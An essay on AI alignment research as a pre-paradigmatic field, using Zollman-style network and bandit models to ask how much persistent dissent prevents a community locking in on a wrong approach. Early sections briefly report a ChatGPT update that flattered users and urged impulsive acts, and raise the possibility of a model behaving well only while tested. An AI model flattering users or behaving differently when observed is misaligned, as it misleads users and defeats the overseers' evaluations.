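# How much persistent dissent a small AI alignment research community needs

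## Alignment research and what dissent means in it

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. They work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at universities and at small non-profit groups, and their field is small compared with most sciences. Some train models to follow written principles. Others write tests to provoke bad behaviour, study what happens inside neural networks, or look for mathematical definitions of notions like "goal" and "agent". They disagree about which of this work will still matter when AI systems become far more capable than the people supervising them.

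Alignment researchers mostly choose their own approaches, influenced by one another's results, what respected colleagues are doing and where the jobs are. Over time most of them may adopt the same approach, while a few dissenters reject it and keep working on something else. Philosophers and social scientists who study science have long asked whether dissenters help a community find the truth or merely divide its effort, and how many dissenters a community should want. Any answer depends on how well researchers can tell a good approach from a bad one, which is unusually hard in alignment.

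### Why success is hard to observe

Most AI research shows that a system can do something. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do certain things, even when someone pushes it to. A score of 99.9% on a test then does little to establish safety, because the safety claim is about the other 0.1%. A developer also cannot work through a complete checklist. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that nobody can list every use and output of a general-purpose model.

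A method can also look sound until it fails. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users extravagantly and urge them to act impulsively. *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, recounts that OpenAI had tested the update before release and that the problem was discovered only through users' reports. That failure was easy to see, but a more capable model might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Navaie notes that passing the test could then itself be a symptom of the problem.

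The largest difficulty is that the systems that matter most may not exist yet. In most sciences, rival frameworks predict different results, and experiments eventually decide between them. *Disagreements about Alignment*, an essay from about 2022, observes that rival alignment frameworks may differ only in their predictions about systems nobody has built. It describes a spectrum of opinion. An optimist at one end treats alignment as an ordinary experimental science, on the view that whoever can align today's systems can align their successors. A pessimist at the other end thinks success today carries no information about those successors. Most researchers fall somewhere between, and their position determines what they count as evidence.

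Events since then have not settled the matter. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike reports that Anthropic's models became markedly better aligned during 2025 by the measure his team trusts most, in which one AI system tries to lure the model into misbehaving and another judges the transcript. He also calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. That advantage was already shrinking by December, when his colleague Jack Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

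Outside checking might compensate for some of this, but there seems to be little of it. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, but independent verification would be uncommon even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 0 to 27.8% of papers. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations.

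### Whether alignment is pre-paradigmatic

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, supplied the usual vocabulary for fields in this condition in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in his sense, is a shared set of concepts, theories and methods, along with standards for what counts as a legitimate contribution. A field whose members have not yet agreed on one is pre-paradigmatic. Kuhn thought that research at this stage amounts to gathering facts more or less at random, a point that Daniel Tan takes up in *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024). Once researchers share a paradigm, they can do what Kuhn called normal science, which means working on puzzles by methods they all accept. Their results accumulate, because a problem that one person has solved stays solved for everybody. Unsolved puzzles also accumulate, and eventually the field enters a crisis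 in which its members argue about its foundations and move to a new paradigm. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) adds that scientists rarely spell out their paradigm, which helps explain how people can disagree about whether a field has one.

Alignment researchers disagree about alignment itself. Dovetail, a group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, notes in its entry *Pre-paradigmatic* that people often apply this label to the whole field because it has no generally accepted concepts, theories or methods. Researchers even dispute the field's name. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) lists variants including "thick", "collective", "socioaffective" and "decolonial" alignment, and argues that the shared word hides disagreements about values behind definitions that look technical. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) asked researchers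 who study models' behaviour and researchers who study their internal representations to adopt a common terminology, which implies that they lacked one.

The opposing case rests on particular subfields. One is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge. In 2025 researchers compared debate with other protocols across four games. Debate did best at a given gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system, although every protocol did worse as the overseen system grew stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) then took up the narrower question of whether hearing a critic gives a weak judge a better training signal than seeing the answer alone. Researchers in this subfield behave like Kuhn's puzzle-solvers, and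 they even share a measure, "performance gap recovered", which Leike cites. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60% on a task and a strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak supervisor's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or three quarters, of the gap.

It is unclear how widely such results apply. Leike says that his team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer, made little progress, and does not really know why. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight protocols in production.

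The more instructive dispute is in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a trained network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the field as having "begun to congeal into a genuine field", with survey papers, a conference workshop, and principles and methods that many of its members share. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and many other institutions drew up a common list of unsolved questions in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

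Later that year, Lee Sharkey went further in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, arguing that the subfield never was pre-paradigmatic because it took almost all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience, including the idea that networks represent things, searching for the input that most excites a neuron, and disabling a part to see what breaks. He sees two "waves" of work within that inheritance. Researchers in the first studied single neurons, and ran into trouble when they found neurons that respond to unrelated things. Those in the second explained such neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network uses overlapping patterns to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and trained another model to separate the patterns. Sharkey thinks the second wave was also in crisis by mid-2025. Its researchers still lacked a satisfactory definition of a "feature", the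 thing they were trying to extract.

Sharkey's argument is good, but less reassuring than its title suggests. He concedes that interpretability could fairly be called pre-paradigmatic if it is viewed as a branch of machine learning instead of neuroscience. He also regrets what the field inherited from neuroscience, since neuroscientists have made limited progress with the same tools. The largest teams have since changed their minds about what the work is for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic a year later.

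Much of the disagreement over whether alignment research is "pre-paradigmatic" is about whether to look at individual subfields or the whole field. In some subfields, researchers do ordinary cumulative science on existing models. But alignment researchers lack an agreed standard for judging whether success on those models will carry over to much more capable ones, which they would need to choose between subfields. "Pre-paradigmatic" therefore still seems the right word for the field when deciding how many people should work on what.

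### Believing, working and speaking

A researcher can disagree with a strategy without saying so publicly. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, discusses the years when Dario Amodei was pushing to scale up OpenAI's language models, partly on the grounds that better safety research needed stronger models. According to the essay, Paul Christiano, the most influential alignment researcher there, opposed this strategy internally, but the author could find no public criticism by him from that period. The account rests on the author's understanding of events inside the company, so it is not conclusive. If it is right, an outsider counting dissenters would have placed Christiano with the majority. The author blames the lack of public criticism on an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people", and admits to having once voted down a critical post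 for fear that it would alienate OpenAI.

Researchers can work on something different from the majority without thinking the majority is mistaken. Dovetail's researchers study agent foundations, where much of the effort goes into finding the right definitions, while the field has moved steadily towards experiments on real models since about the time OpenAI was founded. A researcher may judge that an approach with a modest chance of success deserves a few people, and *Disagreements about Alignment* makes roughly that case for inventing new research agendas.

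Dissent can also be public. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the evidence that had persuaded him and much of the interpretability field of superposition "was misread". He had helped to produce that evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image-recognition network in which a car detector seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons, and they published it as the original example of superposition. He now says that it was the only such circuit he ever saw and that it shows ordinary generalisation. From preliminary audits of a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of what its neurons respond to is explained by one main job per neuron, and that only 2 to 4% remains unexplained.

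Other researchers replied to the essay quickly. Newsroom America (2026), in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. A year earlier, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts had complained that interpretability researchers are treated dismissively, so he is not a habitual sceptic of the field.

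Private doubt gives colleagues nothing to learn from. Public argument can change what they believe and what they choose to work on, but it adds no data unless someone collects some. Only work on the disfavoured approach produces new evidence about it. "Persistent dissent" here therefore means work on a disfavoured approach that continues after most of the community has abandoned it.

### Two ways to go wrong

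Cammarata's essay also shows why it matters how much of this work a community supports. If he is right, interpretability researchers settled too early on a wrong approach, and from about 2022 put much of their effort into untangling networks that were not tangled. If Hilton and Potts are right, people who return to reading neurons one by one may be spending scarce time on an approach that deserved to be dropped. A community with a fixed number of researchers cannot guard fully against both errors, because anyone it keeps on a doubtful approach is unavailable to work on a promising one.

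Which error is worse depends on whether developers will have time to learn from their failures, which is also disputed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail many times, learn from it and still be fine. If so, the field could recover from settling early on a mistaken method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, still fears that there will not be enough time to iterate, and if he is right, the same mistake could be final. But spending years on a hopeless approach also does more harm when time is short, and Leike warns that AI companies are starting to automate their own research and that alignment researchers may not have long.

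### What a simulated community can show

Nobody can rerun the history of a field with more dissenters, so much of the theory comes from agent-based models. These are computer simulations in which many simple agents follow rules and the modeller observes how the whole population behaves. In a model of science, each agent has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in some claim such as "the new method beats the old one". A network determines which agents see one another's results. In each round, an agent picks a method to work on, usually the one it thinks is better, gets a result that depends partly on luck, and revises its credence using its own results and its neighbours'.

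Agents usually revise their credences by Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that a method succeeds 60% of the time, and the only other possibility is 40%. Seven successes in ten attempts are (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5.1, times as likely if the rate is 60%, so seeing them raises the agent's credence to 5.1/6.1, about 0.84. Four successes, which happen often enough even at the 60% rate, would instead lower it to about 0.31. The agent might then give the method up. This kind of choice is known as a bandit problem, and an option that nobody tries yields no further evidence.

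A simulation of this sort can show that a mechanism could operate. In 1971, for example, the economist Thomas Schelling showed that simulated residents who move only when too few of their neighbours resemble them will sort themselves into separate districts, even though each would have been content in a mixed one. Segregation therefore does not require a wish for segregation, but showing that an actual city divided for this reason takes evidence about that city. Similarly, a model in which dissenters rescue a community from error shows that a few assumptions are enough to produce the rescue. We need experiments and historical evidence to learn whether those assumptions hold in a given field and how often the rescue would happen there.

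The simulated agents learn from results that are assumed to provide evidence, however noisy, about the question they are trying to answer. That assumption needs particular care in alignment, where researchers get their results from present-day systems and disagree about how far those results apply to later ones.

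## How a research community settles on the wrong approach

A research community can abandon a good approach even when all its members reason correctly and report their results honestly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how this happens in science, using a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) introduces the model with a story about doctors. They have long prescribed a drug whose success rate they know, and a new drug comes out whose success rate they don't know. A doctor can learn about the new drug only by prescribing it or by hearing from a colleague who has. Doctors who come to think it is worse go back to the old drug and stop producing data about the new one.

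### The bandit model

In Zollman's 2007 version, agents choose between two approaches, A and B. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) gives the mnemonic "All Right" for A and "Better" for B. A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. B succeeds with probability 0.5 + e, where e is small and positive, but the agents know only that its success rate is either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e. Each starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, agents with a credence above 0.5 try B n times, and the others try A n times. All of them then update on their own and their neighbours' results.

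Attempts with A don't change anyone's beliefs, because everyone already knows A's success rate. The simulation stops when every agent is almost certain that B is better, or when every agent is working on A. The second outcome is lock-in. Everyone has dropped the better approach, so they get no new evidence about it and never discover their mistake.

The opposite mistake, overrating B, corrects itself. If B were worse than A, agents who overrated it after some lucky results would keep working on it, get disappointing results and eventually stop, having lost only some time. Agents who underrate B after unlucky results stop working on it, so they never collect the evidence that would correct them, and the damage can be permanent.

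Zollman's 2010 version lets agents consider every possible success rate instead of only two. Each agent represents its opinion of an approach as a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and its best estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). After s successes in n attempts, the parameters become α + s and β + n − s. Zollman drew the starting parameters at random between 0 and 4 and ran the simulation for 10,000 rounds.

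This version allows lock-in without bad luck. Suppose a researcher working alone starts with α = 1 and β = 2 for the first approach, which gives an estimated success rate of 0.33, and α = 2 and β = 1 for the second, which gives 0.67. The true rates are 0.501 and 0.5. The researcher works on the second approach, and after many attempts the estimate for it settles near 0.5. That is still well above 0.33, so the researcher never tries the first approach, which is slightly better.

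Agents in both versions always work on whatever looks best now, even when trying the alternative a few times would be worthwhile for the information. This is a simplification, but there is reason to expect real researchers to behave similarly. Zollman's survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), describes exploration as a public good. Whoever tries the less promising option gives up some expected success, while everyone who sees the result benefits, so individuals may explore too little.

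### A lock-in worked by hand

Let e be 0.05, so that B succeeds 55% of the time and the agents think its rate is either 55% or 45%. The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, which are ln(c/(1 − c)) for an agent with credence c. A credence of 0.5 gives log-odds of zero. Each success adds ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, and each failure subtracts the same amount, so only the number of successes minus the number of failures matters.

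Suppose someone tries B ten times and succeeds three times. Having four more failures than successes multiplies the odds by about 0.45. Anyone who sees this result and started with a credence between 0.5 and 0.69 ends up below 0.5 and abandons B. If B's true success rate is 55%, a result at least this bad occurs about 10% of the time, so a community that regularly tries new approaches will see many such results.

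The effect of a result depends on who hears about it. In a hypothetical group of six researchers with credences in B of 0.68, 0.40, 0.45, 0.62, 0.35 and 0.30, only the first and fourth favour B. In the first round, the first researcher gets three successes in ten. The fourth gets five, which favours neither view and so changes nobody's credence.

If all six see both results, everybody's log-odds fall by 0.80. The first researcher's credence drops from 0.68 to 0.49 and the fourth's from 0.62 to 0.42. Nobody works on B any more, and the community has locked in after one round.

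If the six instead sit in a circle, in the order given, each sees only the results of the two people alongside. The first researcher still gives up. The fourth, across the circle, never hears of the three successes in ten, stays at 0.62 and keeps working on B. If six of the fourth researcher's next ten attempts succeed, about what a 55% rate should produce, that researcher's credence rises to 0.71. The third researcher, who sees the same result, goes from 0.45 to 0.55 and starts working on B as well, so the evidence about B is growing again.

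### Why connections can hurt

In the simulations in Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), communities with fewer links between agents were generally more likely to settle on the better approach, but took longer to do so. Zollman compared three arrangements of three to ten agents: a ring, where each agent has two neighbours; a wheel, which adds a central agent linked to everyone in the ring; and a complete network, where every agent sees every result. He also tested every possible network of six agents.

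Zollman's explanation, which the example illustrates, is that an unlucky run of results in a complete network reaches everyone at once and can persuade the whole community to abandon the better approach. In a sparse network, only a few agents see those results, and others continue long enough to produce better data. Philosophers use the term "transient diversity" for such a period, when a community pursues several approaches before settling on one. The diversity has to end eventually, because agents who never settle keep spending effort on the worse approach.

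In a complete network, the chance of lock-in has an upper limit that can be calculated. All the agents see the same data, so their log-odds move by the same amount, and the agent who began as B's strongest supporter remains so. The community locks in only if that agent's credence falls below 0.5. Let R be the probability of all the data so far if B is worse, divided by their probability if B is better. R starts at 1. When B is better, the average value of R stays at 1 however many results come in, so by Ville's inequality, the chance that R ever reaches some number x is at most 1/x. If the strongest supporter starts with a credence of 0.9, its odds on B are nine to one, so R has to reach 9 before that agent gives up, and the chance of this is at most one in nine.

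If N agents draw their starting credences uniformly between 0 and 1, this ceiling averages 1/(N − 1). With ten agents it is about 11%, and with a hundred it is about 1%. In this model, therefore, the member most convinced of the better approach is a community's main protection, and a bigger community is safer partly because it probably includes somebody who starts out almost certain of that approach.

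### How far the effect extends

Zollman reported that the three networks ranked in the same order under all settings. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this by repeating his simulations over a much wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each combination. They defined the "Zollman effect" as the difference between how often the ring and the complete network reach the right answer. They found that it occurs only when there are few agents, few attempts per round, and approaches that are nearly equally good.

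Zollman used success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, with 1,000 attempts per agent in each round. When Rosenstock and colleagues kept ten agents and 1,000 attempts but raised B's success rate to 0.51, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points, and at 0.525 it disappeared.

A short calculation shows why it disappears so fast. In m attempts with B, successes should outnumber failures by about 2em, while luck typically moves the difference by about √m in either direction, so the ratio of signal to luck is 2e√m. With ten agents, about half favour B at first, and together they make 5,000 attempts in the first round.

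| Success rate of B | Attempts needed, on average, to move a credence from 0.5 to 0.99 | Chance that failures outnumber successes in 5,000 attempts | Ring's advantage, ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | about 574,000 | 44% | present |
| 0.51 | about 5,700 | 8% | under 2 points |
| 0.525 | about 920 | 0.02% | none |

At 0.501 the first round is close to a coin toss, so it matters a good deal who sees the outcome. The first round almost always favours the right approach at 0.525, so a sparse network rarely has a misleading result to contain.

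The number of attempts per round has a similar effect. Rosenstock and colleagues set B's rate at 0.51, varied the number of attempts from 10 to 10,000, and found that the ring's advantage was larger when there were fewer attempts. Small samples produce misleading results more often, so agents who revise their opinions after each round have more chances to give up on B too soon.

Community size had the most striking effect. With 100 agents and Zollman's own success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs, a failure rate of 0.88%, just under the 1% ceiling calculated above. The ring eliminated these failures, but needed an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20. If a round took a month, the complete network would finish in under two years and the ring in about 165. The ring's agents would also make nearly 200 million attempts instead of two million.

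Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network do better than the ring in these simulations, so the ring may still have the advantage Zollman reported, even where it is too small to detect. But an advantage that doesn't show up in 10,000 runs is no reason to organise a research field differently.

### Larger groups and other remedies

*Group problem solving* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2024) gives reasons to think that very small fields aren't the only ones that need to worry about settling on the wrong approach. It simulates communities of 3 to 96 agents choosing between approaches with success rates of 0.5 and 0.49. Each agent starts with weak beta-distributed beliefs, as in Zollman's 2010 model, and makes one attempt per round. The simulations vary a community's size and its density (the share of all possible links between agents that exist) independently.

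Sparser networks did better only in communities of up to eight agents after 2,000 rounds, and up to twelve after 10,000. Larger communities did best at intermediate density, with about 35% of the possible links after 2,000 rounds and closer to 20% after 10,000. In a large and very sparse network, the agents who had found the better approach could not spread it in time. A field with a deadline should therefore have more links than one that can wait.

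Their results for 48 agents also show that communities with the same average success can face very different risks. With the fewest possible links, about 80% of agents ended up on the right approach, and the proportion was similar from one run to the next. With 78% of the possible links, the average was also about 80%, but the whole community ended up on the right approach in roughly three runs out of four and on the wrong one in the rest. A community with 20% of its members on the wrong approach wastes some effort but can still recover, whereas one that has entirely abandoned the right approach no longer produces the evidence that would bring it back.

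A failure rate of one run in four is much higher than the 0.88% that Rosenstock and colleagues found for a complete network of 100. The starting beliefs probably account for much of the difference. Jonard and colleagues' agents begin with opinions worth at most eight attempts' evidence (α and β are each at most 4), so none begins almost certain that the better approach is better, and a short run of bad luck can overturn any agent's opinion. They also make one attempt per round instead of a thousand. A community of 48 people can therefore be small enough to risk settling on the wrong approach if its members hold their views weakly and collect data slowly.

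Jonard and colleagues then looked for a way to combine the benefits of both kinds of network. They divided 96 agents into groups whose members all saw one another's results, with only a minimal chain of links between groups. Then they redirected some links at random so that more of them crossed between groups. Redirecting the first few links improved accuracy a great deal, but redirecting more than about 10% added little. Groups of 12, 16 or 24 did best, with about 10% of links redirected. Each group could settle quickly, sometimes on the wrong approach, and groups that had settled on the right one could change the others' minds through the links between them.

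In a later paper, *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (2025), the same three researchers compared five ways to avoid settling too early: making the network less dense, enlarging the community, strengthening its members' prior beliefs, changing how they learn, and using weak ties (loose links between people who otherwise have little contact). They found that gains in accuracy often took a lot of resources, and the ring of 100 agents is an extreme example. They want anyone who applies these models to real institutions to take this into account.

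These remedies have a common mechanism. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many of the known ways to improve group decisions work because they keep more solutions under consideration while the group is still deciding. These include people's reluctance to change what they are doing, noise in what they tell one another, and sparse networks. If this is right, a community can choose whichever source of diversity has the fewest drawbacks, and cutting communication is only one option.

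### Experiments with people

Experiments with human volunteers have varied who can see whose results, and the findings conflict. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked groups of people linked in networks to search options for those with the highest payoffs. Less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult. Rosenstock and colleagues see this as suggestive support for their conclusion that network structure matters only when a problem is hard.

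Mason and Watts (2012) ran a related search task with groups of 16 and found the reverse. Networks that spread information quickly did better, even though the problem should have favoured slow ones. Jonard and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, while Zollman's survey lists the experiment among studies that together show that limiting information can sometimes help.

Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015) studied a different kind of task, in which people gave an estimate, saw the estimates of those they were linked to, and could then revise their own. In one of their experiments, both the individuals and the group as a whole made smaller errors in a "small-world" network, where most links are local and a few reach across the group, than in a complete network. Zollman points out that this contradicts the usual model of such exchanges, in which people average their neighbours' opinions and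 a complete network should be among the best.

The conflict may arise partly because connections change how people search as well as what they know. Jonard and colleagues cite work by Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) in which well-connected people found more information that their colleagues lacked, but connections could also discourage exploration. Zollman-style simulations omit this change in how people search because their agents follow the same rule in any network.

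None of the three main experiments tests lock-in directly. Jönsson and colleagues' participants gathered no new evidence between rounds, so they could not have stopped gathering it. The two search tasks offered many options with related payoffs, not two approaches of uncertain merit, and groups of this size are a poor guide to a field with hundreds of members. The experiments give some support to the idea that fewer connections can help with difficult problems, but they do not establish that this happens reliably. The simulations also conflict with one another. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) describe a long-running debate over the best network for solving complex problems, in which earlier studies reached contradictory conclusions.

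### What researchers tell one another

The agents in Zollman's model share complete and honest counts of successes and failures. Real researchers also share opinions, summaries and second-hand reports, and the effect of extra connections between researchers depends on what they share.

Angere and Olsson (2016) examined this with Laputa, a simulation in which agents learn from the world and from one another, and track how far to trust each source. Denser networks performed worse here too. Angere and Olsson suggest that the cause is a sort of spam, with more links bringing more low-quality information to everyone. When agents could share only what they judged to be highly certain, and could not repeat a claim without new evidence for it, denser networks performed better. Angere and Olsson conclude that the common advice to young scholars to "publish early, publish often" is doubtful, and more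 so as scientists become better connected.

Researchers can withhold weak claims and still share their data. The data from a failed experiment are useful to a colleague who can combine them with data from twenty others. If the researchers report only that "B doesn't work," the colleague can't combine that with anything, and may count the experiment three times after hearing about it from three people.

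Yet researchers sometimes need to hear one another's verdicts. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated agents choosing between two eighteenth-century theories of burning. In one theory, a burning substance should get lighter because it releases something called phlogiston, and in the other it should get heavier because it takes up oxygen. Eight agents could observe only how much gas the substance absorbed, on which the theories agree, and eight could observe only the change in its weight, on which they differ. The data fitted the oxygen theory.

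When the agents told one another only what each theory predicted, those who measured weight came to favour oxygen and those who measured gas came to favour phlogiston, and they still disagreed as they kept talking. When agents also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. The agents with the decisive evidence could not pass it on by discussing the details of each theory, so they had to tell the others which theory it supported.

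This result is a limited guide to lock-in. Hallgren and colleagues' agents keep receiving observations whichever theory they believe, so they can't cut off their own evidence as bandit agents do. And sharing verdicts worked well because the agents with the strongest opinions had seen the most relevant data. If those opinions had come from an unlucky run of results, sharing them would have spread the error. But the example does apply to specialised fields, where researchers working on different parts of a problem may be unable to judge one another's raw results. Without some exchange of conclusions, each group can remain confident in a different theory indefinitely.

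### Small fields with weak evidence

The three conditions for the Zollman effect describe a community that finds it hard to tell its options apart, and alignment research looks like one. It has relatively few researchers, and they seldom replicate one another's work, so few independent results bear on any given choice. The third condition concerns e, which in the model is both the real difference between two approaches and the difference that shows up in results. In alignment, these can differ. One approach might be far better than another at controlling very capable systems but only slightly better in experiments on present ones, so researchers choosing between them would see only the small difference.

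Suppose twenty independent studies compare two approaches, and each has a 55% chance of favouring the better one. Most of the studies will favour the worse approach about one time in four. A field in this position might well abandon the better approach, and if everyone reads the same twenty studies, everyone might abandon it at once.

Alignment may not fall in this range. Rosenstock and colleagues stress that nobody has a good sense of which real communities match which settings of these models, and their results made them less confident that the effect is common. Changing who sees the results also won't help if experiments on present systems are systematically misleading about later ones.

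Even if alignment is in the range where structure matters, withholding results would be a bad response. Nobody knows in advance which results are the unlucky ones, so any barrier stops good evidence along with bad. In a ring of 100 researchers, each sees 3% of the data the community produces. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to reduce the flow of data when data are scarce. A correct minority also needs communication to persuade everyone else, and the larger communities in Jonard and colleagues' simulations did worse with too little of it. If time is short, the delay from withholding results may do more harm than the error it prevents.

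Lock-in happens because people stop working on an approach, and a community can address that while still sharing everything. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest having some researchers who are stubborn or exploratory enough to keep testing an approach that looks unpromising. They also suggest demanding more data before accepting or rejecting a theory, as social scientists have begun to do in response to failed replications.

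In the bandit model, a stricter standard for dropping an approach could make lock-in much less likely. Suppose researchers working on B drop it only when their credence falls below 0.1, instead of 0.5. The evidence against B then has to be nine times as strong before they quit. For ten researchers who see all of one another's results, this lowers the ceiling on the chance of lock-in from 11% to about 1%, without anyone having to hide results. If B really is the worse approach, however, the community takes longer to find out. With e at 0.05, a researcher whose credence has reached 0.5 needs about 110 further attempts, on average, to get down to 0.1. With e at 0.001, it takes about 275,000.

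## Researchers who keep testing an unpopular approach

Some researchers demand strong evidence before abandoning an approach, without being asked to, because they began with a firm opinion of it. One unlucky batch of data won't make them stop testing it, and their tests keep giving colleagues evidence about the approach. A community that includes such people can share every result and still avoid lock-in.

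### Strong starting beliefs

In Zollman's 2010 model, agents with larger α and β need more evidence to change their opinions. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2022) gives an example. An agent with α = β = 2 expects an approach to succeed half the time, and three failures in a row lower that estimate to 29%. With α = β = 500, the same failures lower it only to 49.9%.

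Zollman arranged groups of seven agents in a ring, a wheel or a complete network, and raised the upper limit on their starting α and β from 4 into the thousands. Each agent made 1,000 attempts per round for 10,000 rounds. As the limit rose, the complete network became more reliable and the ring less reliable. The ring was still the most reliable arrangement at a limit of 1,000, all three did about equally well near 3,000, and the complete network was by far the best at the highest limits.

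The complete network improved because its members no longer dropped an approach together after one bad round, while the ring got worse because its members ran out of time. Suppose an agent's starting opinion carries as much weight as 7,000 attempts and puts an approach's success rate at 30%, when it is really 50%. The agent has to see about 1.4 million attempts before its estimate comes within 0.1 percentage points of the truth, the size of the difference between Zollman's two approaches. That takes about 460 rounds if three colleagues are working on the approach and sharing their results, and about 1,400 if only one neighbour is. If the starting opinion carried the weight of only four attempts, the agent would get that close within a single round. In the ring, the next agent may also have to wait for this one to change its mind.

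Zollman counted a group as a failure if its members still disagreed at the end of the simulation, and groups of stubborn researchers connected in a ring failed for this reason. Stubbornness and sparse communication each keep researchers testing a second approach, but together they can leave a community divided for as long as the simulation runs. This result is the main formal argument that diversity should be transient.

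His scoring is a little harsh on the divided groups because, unlike a locked-in group, they could still recover. But part of each divided group has spent 10,000 rounds on the worse approach, and a field with a deadline may never benefit from a later recovery.

Zollman's stubborn agents still use Bayes' rule to update on every result they see, and enough evidence will always change their minds.

### Resisting unwelcome results

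Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, can protect an unpopular approach in much the same way. In Gabriel and O'Connor's simulations, agents always accept their own results. An agent accepts a colleague's result with probability λᵗ, where λ is the probability of that result given the agent's current beliefs and t sets the strength of the bias. At t = 0, the agent accepts everything. If it considers a result 5% likely, it accepts that result 22% of the time at t = 0.5 and 5% of the time at t = 1.

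The two approaches' success rates differed by 0.001, and each agent made 1,000 attempts per round. Groups with more of this bias settled on the better approach more often, whichever network they were in. The same thing happened when agents ignored the details of a result and considered only which approach it favoured. Biased agents kept testing approaches they would otherwise have dropped after a run of bad luck. They also took longer to agree, sometimes far longer, and the bias helped little when the problem was easy.

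The benefit disappeared in a second version of the model, in which agents completely ignored any result whose probability fell below a fixed cutoff. Some groups then polarised into camps that held different views and no longer influenced each other. In groups of six and nine, the average share of agents with correct beliefs was highest, but only barely, at cutoffs of 20 to 30%, and fell at higher cutoffs.

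That range probably doesn't apply to real researchers, but the contrast between the two versions might. An agent that accepts even one unwelcome result in twenty will eventually take in the evidence against its view, while one that accepts none can stay wrong however much evidence its colleagues collect. Gabriel and O'Connor point out that the two versions would look more alike if the simulations ended early. Mildly biased groups can also stay divided for a long time before they agree.

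### Leaving exploration to others

Researchers could also test an approach they think is worse to find out more about it. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) simulated agents who do this at random. In each round, an agent tries the less promising option with a fixed probability ε, and otherwise works on whatever has done best so far. The worse option always scores 0. The better one scores 1 on average, but with a standard deviation of 9, so a single attempt at it scores lower than the worse option about 46% of the time.

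Agents who rarely explored did better in a ring, as in Zollman's earlier models, while those who explored often did better in a complete network. Rosenstock and colleagues found both patterns when they repeated the simulations with eight agents, setting ε at 0.05 and 0.35, although the differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognise. So if researchers explore enough on their own, a community has no reason to restrict what they tell one another.

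It is difficult to get anyone to test an unpopular approach because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a test takes a researcher 30 days and the result saves six days for each of ten people, including the researcher. The group saves 60 days for the 30 spent, but the researcher ends up 24 days worse off, so each of the ten would prefer that someone else run the test. Kummerfeld and Zollman use this free-rider problem to dispute the common assumption that scientists do best when left to choose their own work.

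People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had volunteers choose repeatedly between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that might be better or worse. In some pairs, the risky option was equally good for both partners, so each could learn from the other's attempts. In others, the partners' risky options were unrelated. At some points, someone working alone should still explore, but someone who can learn from a partner might prefer to wait. In these cases, volunteers who could learn from their partners chose the risky option about 51% of the time, compared with 78% for those who could not. The figures for groups of three were almost the same.

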